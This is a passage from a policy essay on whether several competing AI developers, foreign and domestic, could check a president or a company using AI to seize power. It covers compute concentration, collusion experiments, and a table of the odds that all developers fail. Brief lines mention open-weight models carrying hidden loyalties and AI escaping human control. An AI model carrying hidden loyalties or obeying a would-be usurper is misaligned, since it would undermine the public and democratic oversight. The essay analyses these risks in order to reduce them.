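A new developer helps most when it doesn't share the weakness that a likely plotter could exploit in the others. An American startup that rented Nvidia chips from Amazon would make the market more competitive, but it would do little to check a president or Amazon. Corrigan argues that competition among developers would keep the American industry from becoming a "digital monoculture". Competition is more likely to do so if new developers use different suppliers and methods from existing ones.

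### Developers beyond Washington's reach

If an American order stopped every American developer, a foreign developer could still resist, but few countries can provide one. The effective number of countries where frontier models are released fell from 3.4 in 2023 to 1.8 in the first seven months of 2026, according to Akimitsu's figures.

Computing power is about as concentrated. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. This is as concentrated as if about 1.7 holders had equal shares.

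China's 15% of the world's compute could still support a serious rival, depending on how the American share is divided. On Epoch AI's figures, the five largest American owners hold an average of about 14% each, so China would roughly match one of them if it pooled its compute. If the United States pooled its compute too, it would have five times as much as China. China would then need about 19 months to match the capability the United States had at that point through efficiency alone, assuming the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months. American centralisation would therefore weaken the main foreign check on Washington as well as remove the domestic ones.

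Chinese developers are a questionable safeguard for Americans. They answer to the Chinese government, which would help the opponents of an American president trying to seize power only if that served its own interests. It might prefer a long crisis in the United States to the president's quick defeat, or support him in return for concessions. If it did help the opposition, the president could present them as agents of a foreign power.

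Open-weight models avoid some of these problems because Americans can run downloaded copies without asking anyone in China. But the copies might contain hidden loyalties or weaknesses, and people would have little time to look for them during an emergency. Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model, so a release that helps citizens resist a coup may also help terrorists.

A foreign rival also protects against world domination better than against dictatorship at home. During the Cold War, Soviet nuclear weapons made it impossible for an American president to dictate to the whole world, but they protected neither Americans nor Soviet citizens from their own governments. Two countries with equally good obedient AI could similarly deter each other while each had a ruler nobody at home could remove.

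A close race between two countries could make those rulers more likely. Officials can use a foreign threat to justify merging developers, restricting the best models to a few people, or putting AI into weapons before anyone has checked whom it obeys. A smaller American lead would make China a better check on American power but would leave both countries less time to make their AI safe.

European developers would be more comfortable partners for people resisting an American takeover, because they answer to democratic governments, but they are much weaker. Mistral has no model among the leaders, and it depends on American-designed chips whose supply Washington could cut off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks mid-sized economies probably face insurmountable barriers to developing frontier AI independently, which is a reason for them to do it together. A joint project would give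 several governments some say over one more frontier developer. It would need far more than the EU's 5% of compute, and a supply of chips that the United States could not easily interrupt.

Chatham House, a British research institute, is more hopeful. It thinks the AI race may become multipolar if current trends continue, and that more countries could then develop competitive AI industries. This could happen even if fewer countries train the most capable models, because a competitive industry can be built on products that are cheap, specialised or a year behind. Such products would be useful to people whose government had cut off American AI, but they might not stop someone with much better AI.

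How well a trailing foreign developer can check the leaders' power depends on how fast AI improves. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier developers think AI could surpass humans in every field within three to five years. If they are right, being seven months behind could become a far greater handicap than it is now. If progress slows, Chinese and European developers will have time to catch up and become less dependent on American chips.

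### Two, three, five or more

The table collects the evidence on particular numbers of developers. If one developer makes the bid for power, only the others can stop it, so three developers provide two possible checks. The percentages again assume that p is 0.3 and b is 0.2.

| Developers in total | Chance that all the others fail | Stable in the 2008 coalition model | Unspoken collusion in Huck and colleagues' experiments |
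|---|---:|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | no | some |
| 3 | 12% | yes | little |
| 4 | 7% | no | none |
| 5 | 6% | no | none |
| 7 | 6% | yes | not tested |

A target of two developers is hard to defend, because if one makes a bid for power, only one is left to oppose it, and pairs of firms learn to collude more easily than larger groups. Three is much better, and the market has supported that many for some time. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever led a well-known test of difficult science questions. The same three still lead. But if one of the three makes a bid for power and another depends on it for computing power, only one fully independent opponent is left.

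A fourth or fifth comparable developer would give some protection against that. The coalition model is only a weak reason for caution about having four or five developers, because its assumptions about expelling members fit companies badly. The experiments on collusion are somewhat better evidence because they had real people make decisions as competing firms, though those decisions were about prices and output rather than coups.

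Beyond about five developers, each additional one adds little to the check unless any given developer is very unlikely to act or the new one removes a shared cause of failure. Each also increases the risks of accidents, theft and racing. Davidson, who gives these risks a lot of weight, thinks two projects are probably better than six. Someone more worried about a coup than about AI escaping human control would choose a higher number.

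*AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that compares a dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, grants that having several projects could ease the worry considerably, but objects that a few projects might collude and that "Three Rings" could still mean a lot of centralised power. Its deeper concern is that everyone else would live at the mercy of whoever held the power, even if the holders behaved well. Three companies could leave the public in that position even if they perfectly checked one another. Avoiding this depends partly on whether people can own and run good AI themselves, and whether they can vote out or sue those who control the rest.

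No number of developers is enough on its own. At least two must be close enough to the leader to oppose it, and at least one must be beyond the reach of any government that might make or support a bid for power. They must not all depend on a supplier that could cut them off quickly. They also need a way to find out what is happening and leaders willing to act on it. If p is 0.3 and people want less than a 1% chance that every developer fails, b has to be below about 0.03, however many developers there are. For a country that already has four or five good developers, a second source of chips or a reliable limit on emergency orders would probably help more than another company.
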